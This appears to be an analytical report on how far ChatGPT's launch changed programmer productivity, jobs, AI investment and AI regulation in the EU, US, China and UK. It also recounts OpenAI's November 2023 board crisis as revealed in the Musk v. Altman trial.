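Two versions of the same research reached different results. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) reported that the output of Italian programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub fell by about half for two working days after Italy blocked ChatGPT, and then recovered. Output here means the chance that a programmer publishes a finished version of some software on a given day. It fell by 1.2 percentage points from an average of 2.4%, and only among users who listed an employer. Three broader measures of these users' activity showed no significant change, and neither did any of the four measures for other users. One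 significant result out of eight is weak evidence, although the study also found that more Italians began using tools to get around the block.

The 2024 version, which replaces the first, covers more than 36,000 users instead of about 8,000 and adds Spain to the comparison countries. Without ChatGPT, experienced programmers showed no systematic change in overall output, though they did slightly less routine work such as fixing bugs. Less experienced programmers were about 10% more likely to record any productive activity over the first two working days without it, and the quality of their work rose. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that beginners had been losing time on wrong answers they could not easily spot.

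Neither version shows that an economy had come to depend on ChatGPT within four months of its launch. The ban was easy to evade, and programmers could still use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that also ran on OpenAI's technology. Kreitmeir and Raschky mention Claude and Google's Bard as further alternatives, although Google did not officially open Bard to EU users until July. Like any comparison between countries, a study of the ban can measure only the effects of access to ChatGPT, not those of its launch.

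### Jobs and productivity since 2025

Newer research has focused on young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used records from the American payroll company ADP and found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations since late 2022, even after allowing for shocks that hit a whole firm. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The decline was concentrated in occupations where AI tends to do the task itself, and did not appear where it mostly assists a person.

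The main objection is that ChatGPT's release followed a sharp rise in interest rates during 2022, and the companies that had hired most of the junior programmers in the boom were the ones that stopped. Comparing workers within the same firm removes only part of this problem, since a firm that is short of money may stop hiring beginners in one department and not in another. The Budget Lab at Yale University (2025) looked at the whole American workforce and found no discernible disruption 33 months after ChatGPT's release. The mix of occupations was changing a little faster than in earlier periods, but the faster change had begun in 2021.

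*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records of pay and hours, and ruled out average effects larger than about 1% on either. Workers reported saving around 3% of their time. These results are more compatible with the American payroll study than they seem, because an average over all workers can hide losses among the youngest, and a fall in hiring can leave the pay of people who already have jobs unchanged. The case that AI has reduced hiring of beginners in a few occupations is fairly good, but the case for dating the reduction to ChatGPT's release in November 2022 is much weaker, because few firms had reorganised any work around it by then.

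Productivity research has also moved on to later tools. In a 2025 trial by the research organisation METR, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI tools from early that year. METR's follow-up in early 2026 suggested a speedup instead, but many programmers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI, which made a fair comparison difficult. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (2026) starts its analysis from a 2025 release of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which carries out long tasks by itself, rather than from the release of ChatGPT.

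### Spending on chips and data centres

Microsoft and OpenAI were negotiating a new investment before ChatGPT's release. Microsoft had already invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, and OpenAI trained ChatGPT on Microsoft's Azure cloud. In October 2022, newspapers reported that the two companies were in advanced talks. Microsoft announced the new investment in January 2023, reportedly at $10 billion. ChatGPT's release may have affected the final terms.

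Spending in general rose sharply later. Nvidia's sales to data centres were $3.6 billion in the quarter that ended in January 2023, slightly below the quarter before. They rose to $4.3 billion in the next quarter and $10.3 billion in the one that ended in July. Total capital spending took longer still to rise. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together spent about $150 billion in 2022, about the same in 2023, and about $230 billion in 2024. Although the total was flat in 2023, what they were buying changed, because Amazon was cutting back on warehouses while Microsoft was already spending far more.

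We would expect a delay of six months to a year if ChatGPT had persuaded these companies to buy more chips, since they had to draw up plans and wait for deliveries. But GPT-4, a much more capable model, came out during that delay, so we can't tell from the dates whether the companies were responding to ChatGPT's popularity or to GPT-4's abilities. By 2025 and 2026 the boom had spread beyond the companies that build AI. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* finds that firms with higher AI betas increased their capital spending faster, even compared with others in their industry, while their research spending showed no significant difference.

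### What would have happened without the launch

The strongest argument for calling ChatGPT a turning point is its effect on other companies. Google had capable chatbots but kept them in small trials, partly because false answers could damage its reputation. That worry was reasonable, since Meta had released Galactica, a model for scientific writing, two weeks before ChatGPT and withdrew the public demo after three days of criticism for invented facts. ChatGPT also invented facts, but the public used it anyway. Rivals learned from this and acted within weeks. Google's management declared a "code red" in December. In early February 2023, Google announced Bard and Microsoft put a chatbot into its search engine, Bing. Anthropic released Claude on 14 March, the same day as GPT-4, and China's Baidu presented Ernie Bot two days later.

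ChatGPT influenced when its rivals were released, so their release dates don't show when they would have come out without it. Anthropic had had a working version of Claude since the summer of 2022 but had held it back, in part for fear of speeding up a race. When it released Claude in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT, it was responding to a market that ChatGPT had created. Without ChatGPT, it might have waited much longer.

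Better evidence comes from plans that companies had made before 30 November, most importantly OpenAI's own. OpenAI had finished the main training of GPT-4 in August 2022 and intended to release it. According to the site techyes (2024), some of the team wanted to wait and launch the chatbot on GPT-4. The decision could easily have gone their way. Willison (2025) quotes a Forbes report that OpenAI had shelved the chatbot that autumn in favour of more specialised tools, and went back to it only in November.

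If OpenAI had not released ChatGPT when it did, it would most likely have released a better chatbot in the first half of 2023, and the rush would have started then. A delay of three to six months seems a fair guess. The delay could have been longer if OpenAI had released GPT-4 only to programmers through its API, since a year of API access to GPT-3.5 models had produced no comparable excitement. But by then several laboratories could build a chatbot, and Character.AI had already shown that people would spend hours talking to one, so it seems unlikely that all of them would have held back through 2024.

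### The four tests

Judged by timing, ChatGPT's release looks most like a turning point for public use, which began within days, and for rivals' releases, which followed within weeks. The timing fits other changes less well. Stack Overflow was already shrinking, the mix of American jobs was already shifting, and the large increase in capital spending came more than a year later.

Persistence is the easiest test. People kept using chatbots, and none of the major companies went back to keeping its models in the laboratory.

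Some of ChatGPT's effects were more concentrated around its launch than others. The competitive response was fast and directly traceable to the launch. Most use came later, with better models from OpenAI and its rivals. The effects on jobs are even more diffuse, and much of the current research on them concerns tools that did not exist in 2022.

The remaining question is how much later developments depended on ChatGPT's release. A delay of three to six months would matter in a race as close as the one in *AI 2027*, but only if it had lasted. OpenAI would still have had GPT-4, and the other laboratories would still have been training larger models, so the next systems might have arrived only slightly later than they did. ChatGPT led the public and the technology industry to take language models seriously sooner, but it probably had much less effect on how capable those models became.

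## How much AI policy was already under way before ChatGPT

Governments in Europe, China and the United States had been writing AI policy for years when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Twelve days before the release, the ambassadors of the EU's member states agreed to send their ministers a draft law that included a chapter on general-purpose AI. A week later, Chinese regulators approved rules for AI-generated text, images and video. Neither text was a reaction to ChatGPT, so both are good evidence of what AI policy would have looked like without it.

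The table sorts the main measures of 2021 to 2024 by how far each had progressed by 30 November 2022. "No visible precursor" means no draft, budget or legal mandate for the measure is known from before that date.

| Group | Measure | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already in motion | US: NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | Congress ordered it in January 2021; two drafts in 2022 | Published in January 2023 |
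| Already in motion | US: Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights | Published in October 2022 | No major change |
| Already in motion | China: deep synthesis rules | Draft in January 2022; final text on 25 November 2022 | In force from January 2023 |
| Changed in content | EU: AI Act | Proposal in April 2021; Council text in November 2022 | New rules for general-purpose models; in force from August 2024 |
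| Changed in content | China: generative AI rules | Earlier rules on algorithms and synthetic content | Draft in April 2023; in force from August 2023 |
| Changed in content | US: executive order on AI | Narrower orders in 2019 and 2020 | Signed in October 2023; revoked in January 2025 |
| No visible precursor | UK: AI Safety Summit and AI Safety Institute | None | Both in November 2023 |

### The AI Act before ChatGPT

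In the EU, the European Commission proposes laws. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, and the elected Parliament each adopt a position and then negotiate a common text. The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The proposal regulated AI according to how it was used. It banned a few practices and set strict requirements for high-risk uses such as screening job applicants. For chatbots, it required little more than telling people they were talking to a machine. It added no requirements for most other software, such as spam filters.

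This scheme depends on knowing what a system is for, but a large language model has no single purpose. If a company built a hiring tool on someone else's model, the proposal put the duties on that company, even though it had no control over how the model was trained. The model's developer had few duties or none. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, pointed this out during a public consultation in August 2021.

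The Council first responded by exempting the developers. In November 2021 Slovenia, which then held the Council's rotating six-month presidency, added an article on general-purpose AI to the draft law. Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) records that, under the accompanying text, releasing such a system "should not, as such, trigger any of the requirements or obligations" of the law. Anyone who gave the system a high-risk purpose would take on the duties instead. The presidency's progress report, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), explains that the original developer might have little or no influence over whether the finished product complied.

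France took over the Council presidency in January 2022 and reversed this. Its draft of 13 May, in the Council of the EU's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022), deleted the Slovenian article and put duties on developers whose general-purpose systems might be put to high-risk uses. They would have to manage risks, check their training data, meet accuracy and cybersecurity standards, and keep technical documentation for ten years. They would assess their own compliance, and small and medium-sized companies would be exempt. The reversal came within six months of the Slovenian draft and half a year before ChatGPT's release.

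The Czech presidency kept the duties but postponed the details. Under its text, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), the Commission would have 18 months from the law's entry into force to specify how the high-risk requirements applied to general-purpose AI. It would do this in an implementing act, a secondary rule that needs the member states' approval. According to Open Future's *The Council adopts common position on the AI Act*, these provisions had not changed since late September. The ambassadors approved the text unanimously on 18 November, and ministers adopted it on 6 December, six days after ChatGPT's release.

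ChatGPT fits the Council's definitions well, since they count "generative AI systems" as AI and list question answering and translation among the functions of a general-purpose system. But the text had a large loophole that let a developer avoid the duties by excluding all high-risk uses in its instructions, as long as it did so in good faith and had no sufficient reason to expect misuse. OpenAI could have tried this, and regulators would then have had to argue about whether it should have expected misuse. The Council's text also had no separate rules for the most powerful models.

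Industry was already objecting to proposed rules for general-purpose AI when ChatGPT was released. On 30 November 2022, the day of the release, the employers' federation BusinessEurope (2022) published a statement on the Council's text, complaining that broad regulation of general-purpose AI "defies the logic of the risk-based approach".

### The AI Act after ChatGPT

The European Parliament had not yet adopted its position, so its members could respond to ChatGPT directly. On 14 June 2023 they voted for a new article on foundation models, large models that developers can adapt to many tasks. *The EU AI Act*, published by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, lists the main duties. Developers would have to reduce risks through design and testing before release, limit energy use and register their models in an EU database. Developers of generative AI would also have to guard against unlawful output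 and publish a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data.

The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) explains two differences between the Council's position and Parliament's. The Council wanted to regulate general-purpose systems that might serve high-risk uses, while Parliament wanted to regulate the underlying model before anyone built a product on it. Parliament also wanted to write into the law the details that the Council left to the Commission.

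In the autumn 2023 negotiations with Parliament, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models and proposed codes of conduct instead. France had presided over the stricter draft of May 2022, but it now had a promising developer of its own, Mistral AI, founded in Paris that spring. The boom after ChatGPT therefore created opponents of regulation as well as supporters. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) counts general-purpose AI among the most controversial subjects of the talks.

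Negotiators reached a deal on the night of 8 December 2023, which the Council of the EU's *Timeline* dates to the 9th. The final law has two levels of duties:

- All developers of general-purpose models must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. They must also write technical documentation and inform companies that build on their models, although most open-source developers are exempt from these two duties.
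- Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate and attack-test them, report serious incidents and protect them from theft and tampering.

The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. A draft from late November 2023 set the threshold ten times higher. A new AI Office in the Commission enforces these rules, while national authorities supervise most other uses of AI.

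The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, test models and restrict their sale. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. The duties, which were not in the 2021 proposal, have therefore become enforceable before the high-risk rules at the centre of that proposal.

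### Whether ChatGPT exposed the gap

Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute argues in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* (2026) that ChatGPT made "politically impossible to ignore" a gap that the EU's negotiators already knew about. Uuk helped shape the rules on general-purpose AI and so has an interest in presenting them as the result of foresight.

Other accounts date the discovery later. According to the Berkman Klein Center, it became clear after ChatGPT's release that the Commission's draft had "a significant hole", which Parliament could fill only because the timing was fortunate. Gstrein and colleagues write that ChatGPT's popularity surprised EU legislators in 2023. *Legislatures and Legislation in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Bar-Siman-Tov, 2025) quotes the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha's view that generative AI was "not yet on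 the radar of EU policymakers" when the Commission wrote its proposal.

Smuha and Uuk agree that the April 2021 proposal had a gap, but disagree about when people noticed it. The Council's drafts support Uuk. Smuha's remark may well be right about early 2021, but by November 2022 the Council's definition of AI named generative systems. Uuk's account credits Slovenia with the first move towards treating general-purpose AI separately, but it omits that this move was an exemption, which makes the Council look better than it should.

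The Berkman Klein Center argues, plausibly, that the timing of ChatGPT's release mattered. In November 2022, the European Parliament's committees expected to vote on the AI Act in the first quarter of 2023. They voted in May, after long arguments over general-purpose AI and other issues. If ChatGPT had come out three to six months later, as it might well have, the committees could have voted before the public paid much attention to language models. Negotiators could still have added rules in autumn 2023, but with less preparation and with European elections due in June 2024.

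Without ChatGPT, the AI Act would probably still have regulated general-purpose AI in some form. If the Council's version had followed the Act's actual timetable, the Commission would have had to work out the details by February 2026, six months after the final Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply. Lawmakers later added the duties for every general-purpose model, the extra level for the most powerful ones and central enforcement. ChatGPT probably contributed to these additions, as did GPT-4 and the groups that had been asking for such rules since 2021.

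### More speeches but similar stories

If ChatGPT made the gap politically impossible to ignore, politicians should have talked about AI more after its release. *When Politicians Talk AI* (Suter, Ma and colleagues, 2025) found that discussion of AI rose steeply after the release in all four legislatures it studied from 2014 to 2024: the US Congress, the European Parliament, Singapore's parliament and the Swiss Federal Assembly. Concerns about ethics and regulation were the main driver. According to *Uncovering AI Governance Themes in EU Policies using BERTopic and Thematic Analysis* (2025), the researchers identified the themes by using software to group texts by meaning, and then two people independently sorted the groups.

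Anne Goldmann and Sandra Plümer seem to have found the opposite. They studied the narratives about AI in European Parliament documents from 2020 to 2024, looking at who appeared as a hero, who benefited, and whether politicians could control the technology. *How the European Parliament discussed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary from CAIS, the German internet research institute where Goldmann works, reports that these narratives hardly changed, even after ChatGPT. Throughout, they presented AI as something that good regulation could govern.

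The two findings are compatible because speeches on AI can change in number and subject while the narrative stays the same. Suppose that a parliament hears 50 speeches on AI in one year, and in 35 of them the speaker describes regulation keeping the technology under control. Two years later it hears 300, and 210 have that narrative. The number of speeches has risen sixfold, but the share with that narrative is still 70%. A speaker may also move from AI in border security to ethical worries about chatbots and still conclude that the EU can manage the problem with the right law.

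Narratives may also be too coarse a measure to pick up policy changes. Parliament's narratives stayed the same during a period in which it voted for a new article on foundation models, and that article mattered a great deal to companies that train such models. The study may also have used too few documents. *Contrasting AI Narratives in Parliaments*, a related paper by Goldmann, used 18 documents from the European Parliament over the same five years. If Goldmann's study with Plümer used a similar set, it had fewer than four documents a year and could easily have missed a modest change.

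The surge in speeches also calls for careful interpretation. The European Parliament would have discussed AI more in 2023 and 2024 anyway, because the AI Act was due for its main votes. The rise in the other three legislatures is better evidence, since none of them had a comparable law scheduled. But a count of speeches cannot separate the effect of ChatGPT from that of GPT-4.

Legislatures had also been paying more attention to AI before 2022. Bar-Siman-Tov cites Stanford University's AI Index, which counted legislative proceedings that mention AI in 75 countries and territories. The number grew more than ninefold between 2016 and 2024, an average of about 32% a year, but by 21% in 2024. Establishing whether growth jumped in 2023 would require the numbers for each year. But comparing the years before and after ChatGPT without allowing for the earlier trend would exaggerate its effect.

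### The United States before and after the 2023 order

American AI policy also long predates ChatGPT. The House of Representatives formed an AI caucus in 2017, and the Senate formed one in 2019. *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* (Schiff, 2023) analysed 63 federal strategy documents from 2016 to 2020 and found that ethics came up often but rarely led to specific policies. Most of the proposals were about research funding, skilled workers, data and national security. The Biden administration also issued its chip export controls almost eight weeks before ChatGPT was released.

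The AI Risk Management Framework is the clearest case of a policy that ChatGPT did not cause. NIST, the US government's standards agency, published this voluntary guide to finding and reducing the risks of AI on 26 January 2023. Congress had ordered it two years earlier, with a deadline of January 2023. Because it came out eight weeks after ChatGPT's release, an event study with a short window might wrongly count it as an effect of ChatGPT. NIST did adapt the framework later, with a supplement on generative AI in July 2024.

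The White House published its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in October 2022. The Blueprint set out five principles, including protection from discrimination by algorithms and the option of dealing with a person instead of an automated system. It mainly addressed automated decisions on matters such as jobs, loans and medical care, and it had no legal force.

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 combined this older agenda with a new one. Its sections on discrimination, privacy and the government's own use of AI continued earlier work. The new part, which had no counterpart in the Blueprint, used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to require companies to tell the government when they trained models with more than $10^{26}$ operations and to share their safety test results. These requirements followed voluntary promises that the White House had obtained from seven AI companies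 in July 2023, during the boom that ChatGPT had started.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, within hours of taking office and on the day DeepSeek released R1. The reporting requirement for large models, which owed the most to the boom, therefore ended after 15 months. The NIST framework, which Congress had ordered before ChatGPT, remained in place, although in its July 2025 AI plan the new administration told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, diversity and climate change.

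State legislatures have been more active than Congress. They introduced nearly 150 AI bills between 2019 and 2022, often with support from both parties, according to *How New Issues Become Polarized* by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff. In a national database, Jacobson and colleagues initially identified 19 possible cases of AI bills that had become law in those years. The AI Index counts 131 state laws on AI in 2024 alone. The two counts use different definitions, but the gap is too wide for that to explain all of it. States were already regulating AI before ChatGPT, and they did so much faster afterwards.

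### China's rules on synthetic content

China regulated AI-generated content earlier than the EU or the United States. Its rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022 and created a public register of algorithms. By then China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, had also published draft rules on "deep synthesis", its term for technology that generates or alters content. Deepfake videos were the main worry, but the rules also applied to text generation and question-and-answer dialogue, and so to chatbots. The final version, dated 25 November 2022, five days before ChatGPT's release, required providers to verify users' identities and to label output that might mislead people.

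The regulator added to its earlier rules once Chinese companies began to build rivals to ChatGPT. It published draft rules on generative AI on 11 April 2023, less than four weeks after Baidu presented Ernie Bot. The draft required AI-generated content to be true and accurate, which no language model could guarantee. The final rules, in force from 15 August, only required providers to take effective measures to improve accuracy, and they exempted systems not offered to the public. They also added duties on training data, which the earlier rules had barely covered.

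The speed and contents of China's generative AI rules suggest a response to the chatbot boom, but the regulator reused the labels, security assessments and algorithm register that it already had. Without ChatGPT, China would still have controlled what chatbots could publish, and it would probably have written specific rules for them when domestic companies launched chatbots.

### The British summit and institute

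British policy changed direction more clearly. In July 2022 the government proposed to leave AI to existing regulators, such as those for medicines and financial services, without a new law, and it repeated this proposal in a March 2023 white paper. Its 2021 national strategy had said that the government took the long-term risk of "non-aligned" artificial general intelligence seriously, but had not proposed an international summit or a public body to test models.

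In April 2023 the British government promised £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models. In June the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced a summit on AI safety, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. At the summit, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU signed a declaration on the risks of the most advanced AI. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, which tests powerful models for dangerous abilities such as helping with cyberattacks. The United States announced its own institute, inside NIST, in the same week as the summit. Both institutes have survived a change of government, but their new names omit the word "safety".

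ChatGPT was only one of the causes of Sunak's summit on extreme AI risks. In March 2023, soon after the release of GPT-4, thousands of people signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training more powerful systems. In May, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to that of pandemics and nuclear war. Sunak had met all three a few days earlier. These events were more directly related to the summit's subject than ChatGPT was, although far fewer people would have listened to the warnings if they had never used a chatbot.

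A short delay to the boom might have mattered more for the summit than for the technology. If the boom had started three to six months later and the summit had moved with it, Sunak would have hosted the summit between February and May 2024. He called a general election in late May and lost it in July. With a slightly longer delay, a new government that had not proposed a summit would have had to decide whether to hold one.

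## The OpenAI board crisis and what followed from it

OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, two weeks after the Bletchley Park summit. The directors said little at the time about their reasons, and most of the detailed evidence comes from a later lawsuit. In 2024 Elon Musk sued OpenAI, Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Microsoft, accusing them of betraying OpenAI's mission as a nonprofit. The case, Musk v. Altman, went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026, and three of the four directors who had removed Altman testified.

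### A 52-page memo

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, said in a deposition on 1 October 2025 that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. It had not seemed feasible while most directors were friendly with Altman, but several of them left in quick succession. By the autumn of 2023 the board consisted of Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and three independent directors. The independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. Together with Sutskever, they made up four of the six members, the smallest possible majority.

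At the independent directors' request, Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo, based largely on screenshots from Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer. He wrote on the first page that Altman showed "a consistent pattern of lying" and set executives against one another. According to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026), he also accused Altman of creating an environment bad for developing AI safely. He sent the memo only to the three independent directors, in a disappearing email, because he worried about leaks.

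Much of the memo was second-hand. For example, Sutskever wrote that Altman lied to Murati about the company lawyer's view on a safety review of a new model, GPT-4 Turbo. Sutskever had not asked the lawyer, and in 2025 he still didn't know whether the review had taken place. He said the process of removing Altman was "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience.

The independent directors also had doubts about Altman. Toner testified that there was "no one single cause" but a pattern involving his honesty and his resistance to oversight, according to *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026). McCauley told the court that OpenAI's structure could resist pressure from investors only if its leaders kept the board informed. She said the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", according to Piedmont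 Exedra.

### From the firing to the return

The four directors signed Altman's dismissal on Thursday 16 November and chose Murati as interim chief executive, according to *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026). They said in the next day's announcement (OpenAI, 2023) that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples. They also removed Brockman as chairman but expected him to stay at the company. He resigned within hours, and *AI coup* (SiliconANGLE, 2023) reported that three more people left that evening, including Jakub Pachocki, the director of research.

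Over the weekend, probably on Saturday, the directors discussed a merger with Anthropic. Sutskever remembered a call in which Anthropic's leaders, Dario and Daniela Amodei, said they were excited about the idea but raised practical obstacles. Sutskever opposed the merger, while the other directors were "a lot more supportive". The talks soon ended. The Information points out that the deal might have put Dario Amodei in charge of OpenAI.

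Meanwhile, OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. As Sutskever remembered it, Toner replied that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. Sutskever thought that could be true in "extreme circumstances", but not in these. The four directors who fired Altman had not agreed on how much damage to OpenAI they would accept.

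On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Murati had supplied much of the evidence against Altman, but she was now trying to bring him back. She and Altman exchanged 78 text messages between Sunday evening and Monday morning. When he asked which way things were going, she replied, "Directionally very bad." Toner testified that Murati had wanted the board to make its decision look legitimate before she would serve as interim chief. According to Toner, Murati was waiting to see which side would win and didn't realise that her own support would have done much to legitimise the decision and could have determined the outcome.

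Late on Sunday Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research team at Microsoft. Fortune (2023) reported that on Monday 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened in a letter to follow them. The number soon passed 750. Murati was the first to sign, and Sutskever also signed. He later said he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way about the firing.

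Not everyone who signed did so to support Altman. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that she signed because she feared her colleagues would otherwise go to Microsoft, which she expected to care less about safety. Many employees also had money at stake, since OpenAI was arranging for them to sell shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion.

The board agreed on Tuesday 21 November to take Altman back. Piedmont Exedra reports that Altman testified he would return only if the old board left and a new one was "stable" and "would work with me". Only D'Angelo kept his seat, and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and the economist Larry Summers joined him. Sutskever voted for the reinstatement, which he called "a Hail Mary" (a desperate last attempt), because he feared that the turmoil would destroy OpenAI.

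### What the trial did and did not settle

Altman denied in court that the board had fired him for lying, and attributed the firing to miscommunication and a breakdown in trust. Murati stood by her criticisms. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) reports that she complained Altman told different people opposite things. But she described her concerns as "completely management related", which doesn't fit the popular story that the board stopped a reckless company from building dangerous AI.

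An earlier investigation by WilmerHale, a law firm hired by the new board, had reached a similar conclusion. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, WilmerHale said that the board had acted within its powers, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also said that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not caused the firing. This fits most of the directors' testimony if they objected more to what Altman told them about safety procedures than to any particular product.

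WilmerHale's findings deserve some caution because OpenAI published only a summary, and one witness told The Washington Post that the firm had offered no way to share information confidentially. The trial witnesses also had their own interests. Musk owns a competitor to OpenAI, Murati had founded another, and Sutskever still held a stake in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his lawyers. The undisputed parts of the testimony, such as the dates, the text messages and the memo's existence, are therefore more reliable than the witnesses' explanations of one another's motives.

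The verdict did not resolve these disagreements. On 18 May 2026, an advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late, according to Associated Press' *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the finding and dismissed the claims, so she did not have to decide whether Altman had deceived the board or whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission.

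### Microsoft's share price

OpenAI had no listed shares, so the closest measure of the market's reaction was Microsoft's share price. Jones (2023) reports in *Satya Nadella added $63 billion in market value for Microsoft* that the price fell by nearly 2% within minutes of the announcement on Friday afternoon, from $373 to $367. With 7.4 billion shares outstanding, this was a loss of about $45 billion in market value, more than three times the $13 billion that Microsoft had pledged to OpenAI. At midday on Monday, the next trading day, the shares reached a record $378.

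The $63 billion gain in Jones's headline is measured from Friday's close, after the shares had fallen. The gain from the price just before the announcement was $5 a share, or 1.3%. American shares also rose about 0.7% on Monday, so perhaps half of that gain was specific to Microsoft. Microsoft's shares often move that much on an ordinary day.

Microsoft's share price on Monday also reflected investors' expectation that Altman and much of OpenAI's staff would move to Microsoft, but by Tuesday night Altman had agreed to return to OpenAI. The share price's quick recovery suggests that investors expected Microsoft to keep access to the people and technology it needed, whoever won. It doesn't show how much the nonprofit board's defeat mattered for anyone else.

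### Directors and researchers

The crisis caused the change of board, because Altman made a new board a condition of his return. In March 2024 he regained his seat, and three new directors joined: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, the head of the grocery delivery company Instacart. OpenAI also set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline and tightened its rules on conflicts of interest.

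Zvi Mowshowitz, in the newsletter thezvi, objected that the new directors had no known expertise in AI and no known views on its most serious risks, which left nobody except perhaps D'Angelo to check Altman's technical claims. Mowshowitz also noted that the new directors had no known strong ties to Altman and that investors had gained no seats. OpenAI partly filled the gap in expertise in August 2024 by appointing Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, to the board.

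The crisis's role in the departures of safety staff is less clear. Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the Superalignment team together, both left in May 2024. OpenAI disbanded the team shortly afterwards. It had worked on methods for controlling AI much more capable than people. Late that year OpenAI also dissolved the AGI Readiness team, which studied the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most work. Campbell, who was on that team, testified that about half of its members left the company.

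Sutskever said he left because he had "a big new vision" that suited a new company better. But he had tried to remove Altman, failed and lost his board seat, so the crisis very probably hastened his departure. He might have left eventually anyway, because he had wanted Altman gone for a year. Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time and that his team had struggled to get computing power. These problems could have led him to leave even without the crisis, although afterwards there were fewer directors likely to take his side.

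OpenAI had also lost senior people over similar disagreements before the crisis. The Amodeis left in 2020 over differences about how to run an AI company given the technology's risks, and founded Anthropic with other former colleagues. One earlier wave isn't enough to calculate a normal rate of departures, but it is a reason not to attribute every departure in 2024 to the crisis of November 2023.

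The same caution applies to new companies. Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024, and the crisis probably brought that forward. Murati stayed at OpenAI for ten months after the crisis. Hetzner (2024), in *Sam Altman says it's relentless and all-consuming to run OpenAI teams*, reports that she resigned in September 2024 alongside the research leader Barret Zoph, while Altman was planning to free the business from the nonprofit's control. She then founded Thinking Machines Lab. She might have done so even without the crisis, since she had complained in writing about Altman's management in September 2022, and by 2024 investors were offering well-known AI researchers enormous sums to start companies.

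### Microsoft and the 2025 restructuring

Microsoft had learned that a board on which it had no seat could endanger its largest AI partnership overnight. Nadella told the court that OpenAI had been "amateur city" during the crisis, according to Courthouse News. On 20 November 2023 he had signalled that Microsoft would take a bigger part in OpenAI's governance (Jones, 2023, *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing, Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance changes*). Microsoft joined the new board as a non-voting observer but gave up that position in July 2024, while competition regulators were examining the partnership.

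The terms of the partnership changed much more in October 2025. According to Fortune (2025), Microsoft received a 27% stake in OpenAI's business, worth about $135 billion, and access to its technology until 2032, including any AGI, which the original contracts had excluded. In exchange, Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to provide OpenAI's cloud computing. The crisis gave Microsoft a good reason to rely less on OpenAI, and in March 2024 it hired most of the staff of the startup Inflection to build models of its own. But OpenAI also wanted more computing power than Microsoft was willing to supply, and the two were selling competing products to the same customers. They would probably have renegotiated without the crisis, perhaps somewhat later.

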